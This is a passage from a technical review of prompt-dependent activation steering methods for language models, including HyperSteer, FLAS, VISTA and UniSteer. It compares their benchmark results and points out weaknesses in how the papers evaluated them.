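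The extra complexity lets a flow avoid averaging different vectors together. If some questions need (2,1) and others need (−2,1), a perfectly trained flow produces each vector as often as it occurs in the data, whereas a squared-error predictor gives (0,1) whenever the question is ambiguous. The flow can still produce the wrong vector for a particular question. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't compare it with a plain squared-error network, so it isn't clear how much the flow helps in practice.

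The network is also much larger than the one in Learn-to-Steer. For models with 4,096-number activations, it has about 110 million parameters, compared with 0.8 million. Despite its size, it is trained on only 408 pairs, which takes a few seconds.

The predicted vectors are noisy, so the method projects each one onto the 10 to 20 directions that account for most of the training differences. It finds these directions by singular value decomposition without first subtracting the mean, so they can include the difference of means.

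The table shows TruthFlow's results on the other 409 TruthfulQA questions. The score is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6% | 43.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.8% | 47.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 74.4% | 71.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 70.0% | 64.3% | 74.8% |
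| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3% | 61.5% | 73.4% |

TruthFlow beats ITI on every model. Its gain over the unsteered model ranges from 1.3 points on Llama 2 13B to 15 points on Gemma 2. Some of this gain may come from tuning. Wang, Cao and colleagues set the layer, strength, training length and number of directions separately for each model, and they describe no validation questions for choosing these settings. The layer matters a great deal, since on Llama 3 steering at two of the five layers they tried scored below the unsteered model.

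Much of the gain depends on the projection. On Llama 3, the unprojected vector barely raised the score at a strength of 1.0, from 48.0% to 48.2%, while the projected vector raised it to 61.2% at a strength of 4.3. On Gemma 2, the score rose from 58.3% to 64.7% without projection and to 73.4% with it. The strengths differ on Llama because projection shortens the vector, so that comparison can't separate the effect of projection from the effect of strength.

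A difference-of-means vector at the same layer, with its own tuned strength, would be the natural baseline. ITI is a weaker substitute because it steers selected attention heads instead. If the projected predictions mostly share one direction, a single vector could achieve much of the gain. Comparing the network with this baseline would show whether its 110 million parameters learn anything useful from 408 questions beyond that direction.

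The gains mostly disappear on other question sets. Wang, Cao and colleagues trained TruthFlow on all of TruthfulQA and tested it on three other datasets using Llama 3. The truthful rate rose from 36.74% to 36.82% on HaluEval, from 57.78% to 58.01% on Natural Questions, and from 64.02% to 64.90% on TriviaQA. The first two gains are about eight questions each, out of 10,000 and 3,610. These results are better evidence that TruthFlow does little harm on these datasets than that its corrections transfer, though the paper describes the improvements as significant. By comparison, ITI lowered the truthful rate on all three by 5 to 11 points. However, Wang, Cao and colleagues retuned TruthFlow for each dataset and cut its strength from 4.3 to between 0.5 and 1.5, which would limit both harm and benefit. TruthFlow can also do real damage on mathematics, which these tests don't cover.

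### Rescaling the input's own activations

A steering vector can depend on the prompt without a network to predict it. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, use contrastive pairs only to decide which parts of the activation to change. Their method, SADI, computes the difference of means across all layers and selects the K individual numbers with the largest differences. When a prompt arrives, it amplifies those numbers:

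a ← a + δ(a ⊙ m)

Here a is the activation, m is a list with a 1 for each selected number and a 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and δ sets the strength. With δ = 1 and the first and third numbers selected, (3, −2, 0.5) becomes (6, −2, 1). The added vector is (3, 0, 0.5), and a prompt with different activations would get a different vector.

Like SEA, SADI multiplies every activation by the same matrix. One drawback is that it pushes each selected number further from zero, whether that number is higher or lower in the positive examples than in the negative ones. For example, if a number is typically higher in positive examples but is −2 for the current prompt, SADI moves it to −4, away from the positive examples.

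SADI's accuracy depends on where it intervenes. On seven multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2 7B Chat, the average accuracy was 64.9% without steering, 67.7% with ITI and 68.4% with CAA. SADI reached 70.1% when it rescaled attention heads, but only 66.1% when it rescaled the hidden states, which most closely match the activations that CAA steers. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the hidden-state version lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 56.0%, while CAA raised it to 74.7%. So adapting to the input in this way doesn't reliably beat a single vector, and the better result with attention heads may be partly due to the choice of location.

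### Following a gradient

Li, Li and Huang (2026) propose another approach in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*. They learn a function that scores how strongly an activation expresses the behaviour, then steer in the direction that increases the score fastest. This direction is the function's gradient:

h ← h + α∇s(h)

where s is the learned score. Learn-to-Steer and TruthFlow need a target vector for every training prompt, but a score function can learn from activations with labels for whether they show the behaviour. The gradient then supplies a direction at any new activation.

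Steering along a function's gradient differs from using a single vector only if the function is nonlinear. *WAQS* (2026) points out that a linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so steering along it is static. If s(h) = w · h + b, the gradient is always w. Turning this score into a probability with a logistic function changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

A quadratic score function is enough to make the direction vary with the activation. For example, s(x,y) = xy has gradient (y,x), which is (2,0) at the activation (0,2) and (0,2) at the activation (2,0). These are the two pushes from the earlier example, where their average, (1,1), suited neither half of the prompts. One score function can therefore produce both pushes, as long as the prompts that need them start from different activations.

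Steering along the gradient raises the function's score but may not change the behaviour. A function can separate truthful from untruthful activations using features that accompany truthfulness without causing it, and steering would then strengthen those features instead. The risk is greater for activations far from those in the training data, where the data no longer constrain the function's shape. Learn-to-Steer has a similar weakness, because it trains its network to match a target vector without measuring whether the resulting answer is better.

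## Training a hypernetwork to write a vector from a request

Learn-to-Steer and TruthFlow train a separate network for each behaviour to reproduce target vectors. HyperSteer, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses one hypernetwork for many behaviours. It turns a plain-language request into a steering vector and is trained on whether the steered model writes the right words. After training, it can produce vectors for requests it has never seen. *HyperTransport* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators. For one generator, its network produces a new intervention in 0.258 seconds, compared with 936 seconds to fit one from scratch.

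### From feature labels to training examples

Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 requests from AxBench. Each request is an automatically written label for a feature in GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A typical one is "references to legal terminology and concepts related to law and justice". Wu and colleagues warn that such labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Most requests therefore amount to asking the model to mention something, so good results on them may not carry over to honesty or safety.

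Every request comes with 72 prompts that ask for ordinary text, code or mathematics. For each prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote an answer that includes the requested content. This gives over a million training examples, each with a request s, a prompt x and an answer y. The hypernetwork H outputs a vector, which HyperSteer adds to Gemma's residual stream at layer 20 at every token. Training minimises the language-modelling loss

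L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h ← h + H(s, x))

which is low when the steered model gives each word of the example answer a high probability. Gemma's own weights stay frozen, but the error signal passes back through Gemma to the hypernetwork.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of Gemma, with the last few layers removed in some versions, and training can change all its weights. A small network converts the copy's final activation at the last token into the steering vector.

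### ReFT-r1, a vector trained for each request

The main baseline is ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w per request from 72 texts that contain the requested content and 72 that don't. It uses the same direction to detect the content and to add it. For each token, the detector computes

a(h) = max(0, h · w)

During training, the method averages the k largest values of a in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every activation. The loss is the language-modelling loss above plus a penalty on all the values of a outside the top k, which keeps the detector near zero on most tokens.

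The strength depends on the input during training, but not in the benchmark, where Wu and colleagues multiply the largest detector value found for the request by a tuned factor and use the result for every prompt. ReFT-r1's benchmark scores therefore measure steering with a single vector that has the same direction and length for every input.

### Three versions of HyperSteer

The three versions differ in how much the hypernetwork knows about the prompt:

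- The request-only version reads just the request, so it gives every prompt the same vector.
- The prompt-text version reads the request followed by the text of the prompt.
- The cross-attention version reads the request and also the activations that Gemma computes at layer 20 while reading the prompt.

Cross-attention is attention between two different texts. Each request token looks for relevant prompt tokens and collects a weighted average of what they hold:

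softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q comes from the hypernetwork's activations for the request, K and V come from Gemma's activations for the prompt, and d is the size of each attention head.

For example, take the prompt "Explain the basics of area and perimeter" and the request "references to measurements, specifications, and characteristics of objects". The cross-attention version works as follows:

1. Gemma reads the prompt, and HyperSteer saves the layer 20 activation of each prompt token.
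2. The hypernetwork splits the request into tokens and passes them through 22 blocks. In each block, the request tokens exchange information with each other, then collect information from the saved prompt activations.
3. After the last block, a small network turns the activation at the last request token into a vector of 2,304 numbers.
4. HyperSteer multiplies this vector by the chosen strength and adds it at layer 20 at every token while Gemma writes the answer.

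The steered answer explains perimeter using a 3 m by 4 m rectangle, whose perimeter is 14 m. The comparison answer only says that perimeter is the total distance around a shape. Sun and colleagues label this second answer as unsteered in one place and as prompted in another, so it's unclear which method the steered answer is being compared with.

### Separating two gains

The table gives the average steering score on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. Held-in requests appeared in training, held-out requests did not, and there are 500 of each. All test prompts are new.

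| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer could beat ReFT-r1 because it learns from thousands of requests together, or because it adapts to the prompt. The request-only version has only the first advantage. On Gemma-2-2B it scores 0.512 on held-in requests, almost the same as ReFT-r1. On the 9B model it scores 0.751 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.630, so at that size, training one shared network produces better single vectors than training each vector separately. On requests outside its training set, it still scores 0.633, about the same as ReFT-r1 after training on each request.

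Giving the hypernetwork access to the prompt through cross-attention helps much more. Compared with the request-only version, it adds 0.230 on the 2B model and 0.340 on the 9B model for held-in requests, and 0.235 and 0.301 for held-out requests. The gain is about as large for held-out requests as for held-in ones, so the hypernetwork has learned a way of fitting requests to prompts that generalizes to new requests.

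The hypernetwork also gains more from reading the prompt as Gemma's activations than as text. On the 2B model's held-in requests, reading the prompt as text adds only 0.035, and switching to activations adds another 0.195. The activations can be computed from the text, but the hypernetwork would have to learn that computation. They also use the same coordinates as the vector it has to produce.

But the 2B comparison depends on the layer. Sun and colleagues steered only layer 20, while Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 at layer 10 of the same model. That is above HyperSteer's 0.608 on held-out requests and about halfway from ReFT-r1's layer 20 score to HyperSteer's held-in score. The comparison isn't exact because AxBench uses a different set of requests for each layer. The layer 10 requests don't seem easier, though, since prompting does slightly worse on them (0.698, against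 0.731 at layer 20). On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 does better at layer 20 than at the other layer tested, so HyperSteer's advantage there is more convincing.

### Does the direction need to depend on the prompt?

These large gains from input dependence don't show that a behaviour needs different directions for different prompts. Some of the advantage could come from adjusting the strength, because the versions that see the prompt can output a longer vector for one prompt than for another, while request-only vectors always have length 1 before scaling. The request-only versions are also trained with ReFT-r1's detection penalty, and the others are not.

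Being able to vary the vector's length can't explain the whole gain on its own, because the prompt-text version can vary it too and does much worse than cross-attention. But the cross-attention version may be better at setting the length. Rescaling all its vectors for a request to the same length would show how much the direction contributes. Sun and colleagues don't report this test.

A more basic complication is that the hypernetwork is itself a capable language model. The cross-attention version for Gemma-2-2B has almost as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B itself (0.998 times). It could read the prompt, work out what a good answer might contain, and put some of that content into the vector. In the geometry example, the vector might encode a rectangle with sides in metres as well as a general tendency to mention measurements. The hypernetwork would then supply part of the answer's content,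 and a fixed vector for measurements would perform worse than this method even if the concept had the same direction in every prompt.

One way to test this would be to generate a vector for one prompt and use it on an unrelated prompt with the same request. If the vector contained a plan for the first answer, material from that answer might appear in the second. If the vector worked just as well on the second prompt, the gain would not depend on matching vectors to prompts.

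*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the separate model with small adapters trained inside the steered model's attention layers, though the result is no longer an added vector.

### What happens with a smaller hypernetwork

The ablations give some evidence against the planning explanation, at least for familiar requests. Sun and colleagues trained smaller and simpler versions for Gemma-2-2B, each for one pass through the data, and tested them on ten requests.

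| Cross-attention version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| 4 blocks | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| 8 blocks | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 20 blocks | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| 20 blocks, random starting weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |

The hypernetwork has only two blocks, so it can do little planning of its own, but it scores 0.707 on held-in requests, compared with 0.517 for the request-only version. Most of the gain from adding the prompt as input therefore doesn't require a second full-sized model. However, the hypernetwork reads activations from layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, which may already contain the start of a plan for the answer that a shallow network could use.

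Depth matters more for new requests. Going from 2 to 20 blocks adds 0.026 on held-in requests and 0.074 on held-out ones, perhaps because a deeper network handles unfamiliar descriptions better. With ten requests, small differences such as the 0.013 between 8 and 20 blocks could easily be chance.

By contrast, starting from Gemma's weights adds 0.132 on held-in requests but only 0.041 on held-out ones. This is surprising if pretraining mainly helps the network understand requests, since that should help most with new ones. The randomly initialised network may have needed longer to train.

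Sun and colleagues also tried training the request-only version to copy ReFT-r1's vectors. If Δ is the hypernetwork's vector and Δ* is ReFT-r1's, the loss is

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖²

Both vectors have length 1, so the second term equals 2 − 2cos(Δ, Δ*) and the whole loss is 3(1 − cos(Δ, Δ*)). Both terms therefore measure only the difference in direction. The network trained with this loss scored 0.511 on held-in requests and 0.375 on held-out ones, compared with 0.517 and 0.340 for the language-modelling loss. For a network that sees only the request, then, training on answers is not clearly better than training it to match target vectors. Sun and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the versions that see the prompt, which have no ready-made target vectors.

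### More requests

HyperSteer does better on new requests when it is trained on more requests. Sun and colleagues trained all three versions on 9, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and 15,571 requests. Each doubling of the number of requests raised the held-out score by about the same amount. The cross-attention version did best at every size.

The largest training set uses nearly all of AxBench's labels, so extending the trend would require a new source of requests. More feature labels might not help with complex behaviours. Sun and colleagues say the narrow range of requests is a main limitation and suggest collecting harder ones, for example from people.

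### How much the vectors vary

Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors, using 250 prompts for each of ten held-out requests, and measured the cosine similarities between them.

| Version | Same request | Different requests |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1.00 | 0.08 to 0.59 |
| Cross-attention | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.42 to 0.71 |

These are averages for each request or pair of requests.

The cross-attention vectors change only moderately with the prompt. If the vectors for a request have about the same length, their average similarity to one another is also the share of their squared length that lies along their mean, which is 79% to 85%. The part that varies is still 0.39 to 0.46 times as long as the whole vector, which is large enough to matter.

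An obvious test would be to average the 250 vectors for a request and steer with that single vector. It might do well, like Makarov's nearly constant version of CHaRS, because training with access to the prompt may produce a better average direction. If the averaged vector scored close to 0.608 on the 2B model's held-out requests, most of the gain would not require input-specific vectors.

Vectors for different requests are also more alike with cross-attention. Their average pairwise similarity is 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the request-only version. So the cross-attention vectors share a large component that has little to do with the specific request. Sun and colleagues attribute this component to shared meaning and wording across the prompts.

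Another possibility is that this component pushes Gemma towards GPT-4o mini's way of writing, since GPT-4o mini wrote all the training answers. GPT-4o mini also grades the results, and might favour answers that resemble its own. When Sun and colleagues trained on answers written by Gemma-2-2B instead, scores were lower. They suggest that Gemma's answers may be worse or that the judge may be biased. ReFT-r1 learns from GPT-4o mini's answers too, but a hypernetwork that sees the prompt may imitate them more closely.

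They looked for further structure among the vectors for a single request and found none, possibly because the test prompts were too similar. So there is no sign yet that these vectors form clusters that a bank could store. Nearly all the request tokens attend to the same one or few prompt tokens, so the hypernetwork may be using a short summary of the prompt.

### Comparison with prompting

According to its abstract, HyperSteer performs "on par with steering-via-prompting". This is true for held-in requests, where the cross-attention version scores slightly higher than prompting on both models. On held-out requests, it scores 0.608 against prompting's 0.762 on the 2B model (80%) and 0.934 against 1.091 on the 9B model (86%).

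The held-out comparison is fairer because prompting uses no training examples, whereas HyperSteer was trained on 72 example answers for every held-in request. For prompting, GPT-4o mini turns the request into an instruction, which goes in front of the user's prompt. Even a held-out request can benefit from some tuning that prompting doesn't get. For each request, AxBench's usual procedure tries 14 steering strengths on five of the ten test prompts, keeps the best and reports its score on the other five.

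Sun and colleagues argue that steering is still useful because users can get around prompts and models can stop following them in long conversations, but these tests cover neither problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a separate comparison, found no activation-steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without larger side effects. Jin and colleagues also train on written requests, but replace HyperSteer's single addition with several small steps.

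### Vectors based on a user's values

A hypernetwork can also take a description of a person in place of a written request. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person's survey answers. An encoder summarises them as 32 numbers representing the person's values, and estimates the uncertainty of each. A hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters then turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B.

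The vector has length 1, and VISTA adds it at layer 10 for every token. During training, the steered model answers multiple-choice survey questions, and the hypernetwork learns to make the person's actual answer more likely. As in HyperSteer, the error signal passes back through a frozen language model. The vector depends on the person but not on the question, so VISTA resembles HyperSteer's request-only version.

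Xu and colleagues tested their method on two surveys. For the World Values Survey, they trained on 3,956 British and American respondents and predicted 73,288 answers from 848 others, using a profile of about 130 other answers from each person. For PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, they kept the encoder from the first survey and trained only a new hypernetwork. Each person's profile came from 18 answers on questions such as whether the world is safe or dangerous.

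| Accuracy | World Values Survey | PrimeX |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the person's own profile | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Vector from the average profile | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Vector from another person's profile | 62.6% | 58.0% |
| Person's own answers in the prompt | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Another person's answers in the prompt | 60.4% | 60.2% |

Using the person's own profile instead of the average profile improves accuracy by 1.6 points on the World Values Survey and 2.4 points on PrimeX. These gains are small but statistically clear. Every vector has the same length, so the gains come only from changing the direction.

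VISTA also scores 2.6 points higher on the World Values Survey than putting the person's answers in the prompt, but the vector from the average profile already beats prompting by 1.1 points. So part of the lead comes from training on the survey, not from information about the individual. On questions where respondents disagree most, VISTA's lead over prompting falls to 0.3 points. On PrimeX, the two score about the same.

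Xu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with another person's profile, where VISTA gains 5.3 points on PrimeX and prompting gains 2.6. Much of this difference arises because the wrong profile lowers VISTA's score to 2.9 points below its score with the average profile. This drop shows that the vector has an effect, but a system in use would be more likely to fall back on an average profile than on a stranger's.

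The steered model also predicts survey answers poorly in absolute terms. On the World Values Survey, 73% of the answers match the most common answer to the question, so always giving that answer would beat VISTA by about 8 points. A small model that predicts answers directly from the 32 numbers reaches 78.9%. The profile therefore contains more information about the person than a single vector passes on to the language model.

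While choosing their design, Xu and colleagues tried using cross-attention to let the vector depend on the question as well, and it did slightly worse than the version without it. But they tried it in only two of 13 trials, with different settings. They also chose the design by how much a person's own profile beat someone else's. A vector that adapted to the question and improved everyone's answers equally would have gained nothing on that measure, so the result is weak evidence about whether question-specific vectors would raise accuracy.

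The vectors reflect recognisable differences between people. On the World Values Survey, they vary most along an axis from secular to religious and traditional views. When Xu and colleagues placed new respondents on this axis using the steered model's answers, the positions correlated at 0.73 with those from the respondents' real answers. On PrimeX, where the main axis runs from seeing the world as safe to seeing it as dangerous, the correlation was 0.59.

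VISTA can also choose which questions to ask a new person. It picks the question expected to reveal most about the remaining answers, and stops when further questions would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from a full set of answers. For free text, Xu and colleagues placed 16 learned tokens before the prompt instead of using a steering vector, so those results don't show whether a steering vector can make a model write from a person's point of view.

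Steering towards a person's values helps mainly when the person disagrees with the majority. On PrimeX, accuracy rose by 11.2 points on answers where the person held a minority view and fell by 3.7 points on the rest. Where accuracy fell, the average-profile vector had often produced the right answer and the personal vector changed it. Xu and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and leaving them unsteered, or using the encoder's uncertainty to set the steering strength. VISTA currently uses the same strength for everyone, regardless of that uncertainty.

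## Replacing one added vector with several small steps at each token

HyperSteer computes one vector after reading the prompt and adds it at every token of the answer. The vector can suit the prompt, but it doesn't change with what the model writes afterwards. If the request is to mention measurements, HyperSteer adds the same vector at the fiftieth token whether the answer already contains three measurements or none. IDEEA and CHaRS compute a new vector for each token, but they compute it only from the activation before steering and add it in a single step.

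Some newer methods split the change into small steps and compute a new direction after each one. In *ODESteer*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on one-step steering and instead repeatedly follow the gradient of a learned function. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) moves the activation along the surface of a sphere at each step so that its length stays the same. Jin and colleagues' flow-based activation steering (FLAS, May 2026) combines small steps with written requests.

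### How FLAS moves an activation

FLAS trains a small network, the FlowBlock, to output a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which an activation should move. The velocity depends on the current activation, the request, and a time t that records how far the move has progressed. For Gemma-2-2B, steering works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of Gemma's first two layers encodes the request. This happens once per request.
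2. When Gemma reaches layer 20 at some token, the FlowBlock reads the activation there. It looks up relevant parts of the request through cross-attention, and collects information from earlier tokens through ordinary attention.
3. FLAS moves the activation along the resulting velocity for a third of the total time.
4. The FlowBlock computes a new velocity from the moved activation, and FLAS takes another step. After three steps, Gemma continues from the final activation.

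With N steps and a total time T, each update is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

where c is the encoded request and tₖ = kT/N. If the velocity were the same vector v everywhere, the N steps would add up to

h_N = h₀ + Tv

This is ordinary steering with α = T.

A velocity that varies with the activation gives a different result. Suppose the velocity at the point (x,y) is (1,x), and T is 3. For a token that starts at (0,0), one step uses the velocity (1,0) and ends at (3,0). Three steps pass through (1,0) and (2,1) and end at (3,3), because each step uses the velocity at the point the previous step reached. With the same three steps, a token that starts at (1,0) ends at (4,6), so it changes by (3,6) instead of (3,3).

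Gemma only receives the final activation, so FLAS still adds one vector, h_N − h₀, at each token, and the small steps are a way of computing it. A large enough network could in principle output that vector directly.

### Training

FLAS learns from the same kind of examples as HyperSteer, using the same language-modelling loss and keeping Gemma's weights frozen. For each example, Jin and colleagues draw T at random between 0.5 and 2. The FlowBlock therefore has to produce useful activations after both short and long moves, and T can later serve as a strength setting. The concept grade rises with T, even up to T = 4, twice the largest value in training, although the loss does not reward more of the requested content at larger T, since the example answer is the same for every T.

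Early in training, the FlowBlock could lower the loss by pushing every activation in one direction that suits all the example answers, whatever the request. To discourage this, a second loss term penalises similarity between requests. For each request in a batch, it averages the velocities of the last step over all tokens, then measures the cosine similarity between these averages. The total loss is

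L = L_answer + 0.1 L_similarity

The penalty matters most for strong steering. Without it, the average concept grade on Gemma-2-2B peaks near 1.05 and then falls as T increases, whereas with it the grade reaches 1.33 at T = 4. Fluency at T = 4 is about 0.85 with the penalty and 0.2 without it.

### Results on new requests

The table shows AxBench scores on held-out requests.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
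|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark. Its lead is large on the 2B model, but its 0.022 lead on the 9B model could easily be chance. FLAS's scores come from 100 requests with ten prompts each, and on the 2B model, the score on a random 100 requests often differs from the score on the full set of 500 by as much as 0.022 (the 95% range is ±0.038). The prompting scores also come from earlier work that used a different set of requests.

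FLAS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used T = 2 for every request, while AxBench's usual procedure tunes the strength for each one. FLAS also works on another model family, scoring 0.960 on Qwen3-4B with requests taken from Gemma's features.

In one AxBench example, the model was supposed to include numerical references when explaining why stars are hard to see in cities. The steered answer mentioned a 90% loss of visibility, 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damages, and attributed the number of lights to a US government agency. These figures appear to be invented, but the answer still scored 1.2 because AxBench doesn't measure accuracy. The prompted answer explained light pollution without any numbers and scored 0.

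The FlowBlock has 98 million parameters for the 2B model, compared with 2.6 billion for HyperSteer's hypernetwork, but it has to run three times for every token. On one GPU, HyperSteer adds about 89 milliseconds while the model processes the prompt and almost nothing afterwards. FLAS adds 20 milliseconds at the start and then 18 for each new token, so it becomes the slower method after about four tokens. With FLAS, the 2B model takes roughly 1.5 times as long to generate a whole answer as it does without steering. Jin and colleagues expect that better code could cut the extra time per token to between 25% and 30%. They also offer a version for Gemma-4-12B, whose flow module has 239 million parameters according to its model card, *FLAS*.

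### Which parts account for the gain

Jin and colleagues changed one part of FLAS at a time and tested each version on the 2B model's held-out requests.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method, three steps | 1.015 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| No similarity penalty | 0.932 |
| No cross-attention to the request | 0.109 |
| Steering at layer 15 instead of 20 | 0.946 |

More than three steps brought no significant improvement, and steering at layer 10 did about as well as at layer 20.

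FLAS scores 0.407 higher than HyperSteer on this model. Its one-step version scores 0.229 higher, so more than half of the gain doesn't require several steps. The one-step version computes a separate vector for each token, but it also differs from HyperSteer in its architecture and in the similarity penalty used in training. None of these ablations gives every token the same vector, so they can't show how much of the 0.229 comes from adapting to the token. One could test this by computing the change at the last token of the prompt and adding it throughout the answer, as Learn-to-Steer does.

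The other 0.178 comes from using three steps instead of one, but the cause may be the extra computation rather than the path itself. Each step runs the FlowBlock again, so three steps use three times as much computation as one, much like a network with three layers that share weights. Testing a single step computed by a deeper network would separate the two explanations.

Repeating the update isn't enough to make a weak method work. Yang and colleagues tested ODESteer with one step and with ten, and one step raised the AxBench score slightly more on both Gemma models (by 0.034 against 0.031 on 2B, and by 0.053 against 0.037 on 9B). All four gains are so small that the comparison is weak evidence about how repeated steps affect a stronger method like FLAS.

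Removing the penalty lowers the score by 0.083. The penalty directly counters the similarity seen in HyperSteer, whose cross-attention vectors for different requests have an average similarity of 0.59. Adding the same penalty to HyperSteer would show whether it explains part of the gap between the two methods. Removing cross-attention lowers the score to 0.109, which confirms that FLAS needs access to the request. HyperSteer has that access too, so this can't explain why FLAS does better.

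Another, broader explanation is that the FlowBlock may supply some of the answer's content itself, which was already a concern with HyperSteer. It is trained on example answers, takes all the text so far as input and acts at every token. Jin and colleagues compare it to one additional transformer layer. In this respect, FLAS is closer to fine-tuning a model with an extra layer than to adding a direction for a behaviour.

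The advantage over prompting also seems to depend on training with many requests. Jin and colleagues used nearly all of AxBench's roughly 16,000 requests, and when they trained on only nine, most held-out scores were close to zero. Yang and colleagues retested FLAS with 500 training requests, and it did worse than prompting on both models. Its effect was also weaker in other languages.

### Curved paths and different tokens

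Jin and colleagues also studied the paths the activations follow by training a ten-step version, recording its velocities at the first 40 tokens of each answer, and comparing them across steps. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps point in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The early steps have similarities below 0.25 with the late ones, so the paths bend. Paths for different requests start in a shared direction, then turn towards separate regions.

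They conclude that effective steering needs curved paths, but their training loss may have produced this shape. The similarity penalty applies only to the last step, so it pushes the final directions apart but allows the early ones to be the same. This would likely make the paths start in the same direction and then turn. Repeating the analysis on a version trained without the penalty would show whether the paths still bend. The velocity also depends on t, so the path could bend even if the FlowBlock ignored the moving activation.

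The evidence that FLAS treats tokens differently is more direct. With three steps and T = 2, the total changes at different tokens of the same text have an average cosine similarity of only 0.294. If these changes have about the same length, about 29% of their squared length lies along their mean, so a single vector for the whole text would lose most of the change. Nearby tokens get more similar changes, and the changes at prompt tokens differ from those at answer tokens.

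This doesn't prove that the variation is useful. Some of it might have little effect on the output, and CHaRS showed that a nearly constant vector can account for much of an adaptive method's benefit. A simple test here, too, would be to average the changes over all tokens and steer with the result.

### Learning which activations go with a request

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses small steps and written requests, but its network learns what activations look like when a text fits a description, such as "Be evil" or a list of formatting rules, whereas FLAS learns to make the steered model write the example answers.

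It uses flow matching, like TruthFlow, but TruthFlow moves from a question's activation to a difference vector, while UniSteer moves from random noise ε to a complete activation a, taken from a text that fits description c. With a_t = (1 − t)ε + ta, the loss has the same form as TruthFlow's:

E‖v(a_t, t, c) − (a − ε)‖²

The network also receives the layer and the token's position. Shi and colleagues trained it on about 270,000 examples from datasets on personality traits, helpfulness, safety, formatting rules and AxBench concepts. The examples don't need to come in contrastive pairs, and training never runs the steered model. But this means the loss never measures whether an edited activation changes the answer, a weakness UniSteer shares with Learn-to-Steer.

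UniSteer moves the current activation part of the way back towards noise, using a description of the current behaviour, then forward again, using a description of the requested behaviour. If the two descriptions were the same, the activation would return to roughly where it started. Moving further back makes the edit stronger, but generating a new activation from pure noise would erase what the text is about. Shi and colleagues went back halfway for personality traits and truthfulness, 60% of the way for AxBench, and 10% for formatting rules.

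The method also exaggerates the effect of the description. The network computes one velocity with the description and one without it, and the method multiplies the difference by a guidance weight. The weights searched on AxBench ranged from 50 to 70. Weights that large probably push activations well outside the distribution the network learned, so the method works less like sampling a natural activation than its training suggests.

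The table compares UniSteer with CAA, ODESteer and LoReFT, which trains a small edit of the activation for each behaviour. Personality scores run from 0 to 100, the TruthfulQA score is the combined percentage, and AxBench scores run from 0 to 2.

| Task and model | Unsteered | CAA | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama 3.2 1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 |
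| Personality, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1 | 28.0 | 54.7 | 47.7 | 77.7 |
| Personality, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 42.8 | 11.7 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.0 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| AxBench, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| AxBench, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
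| AxBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

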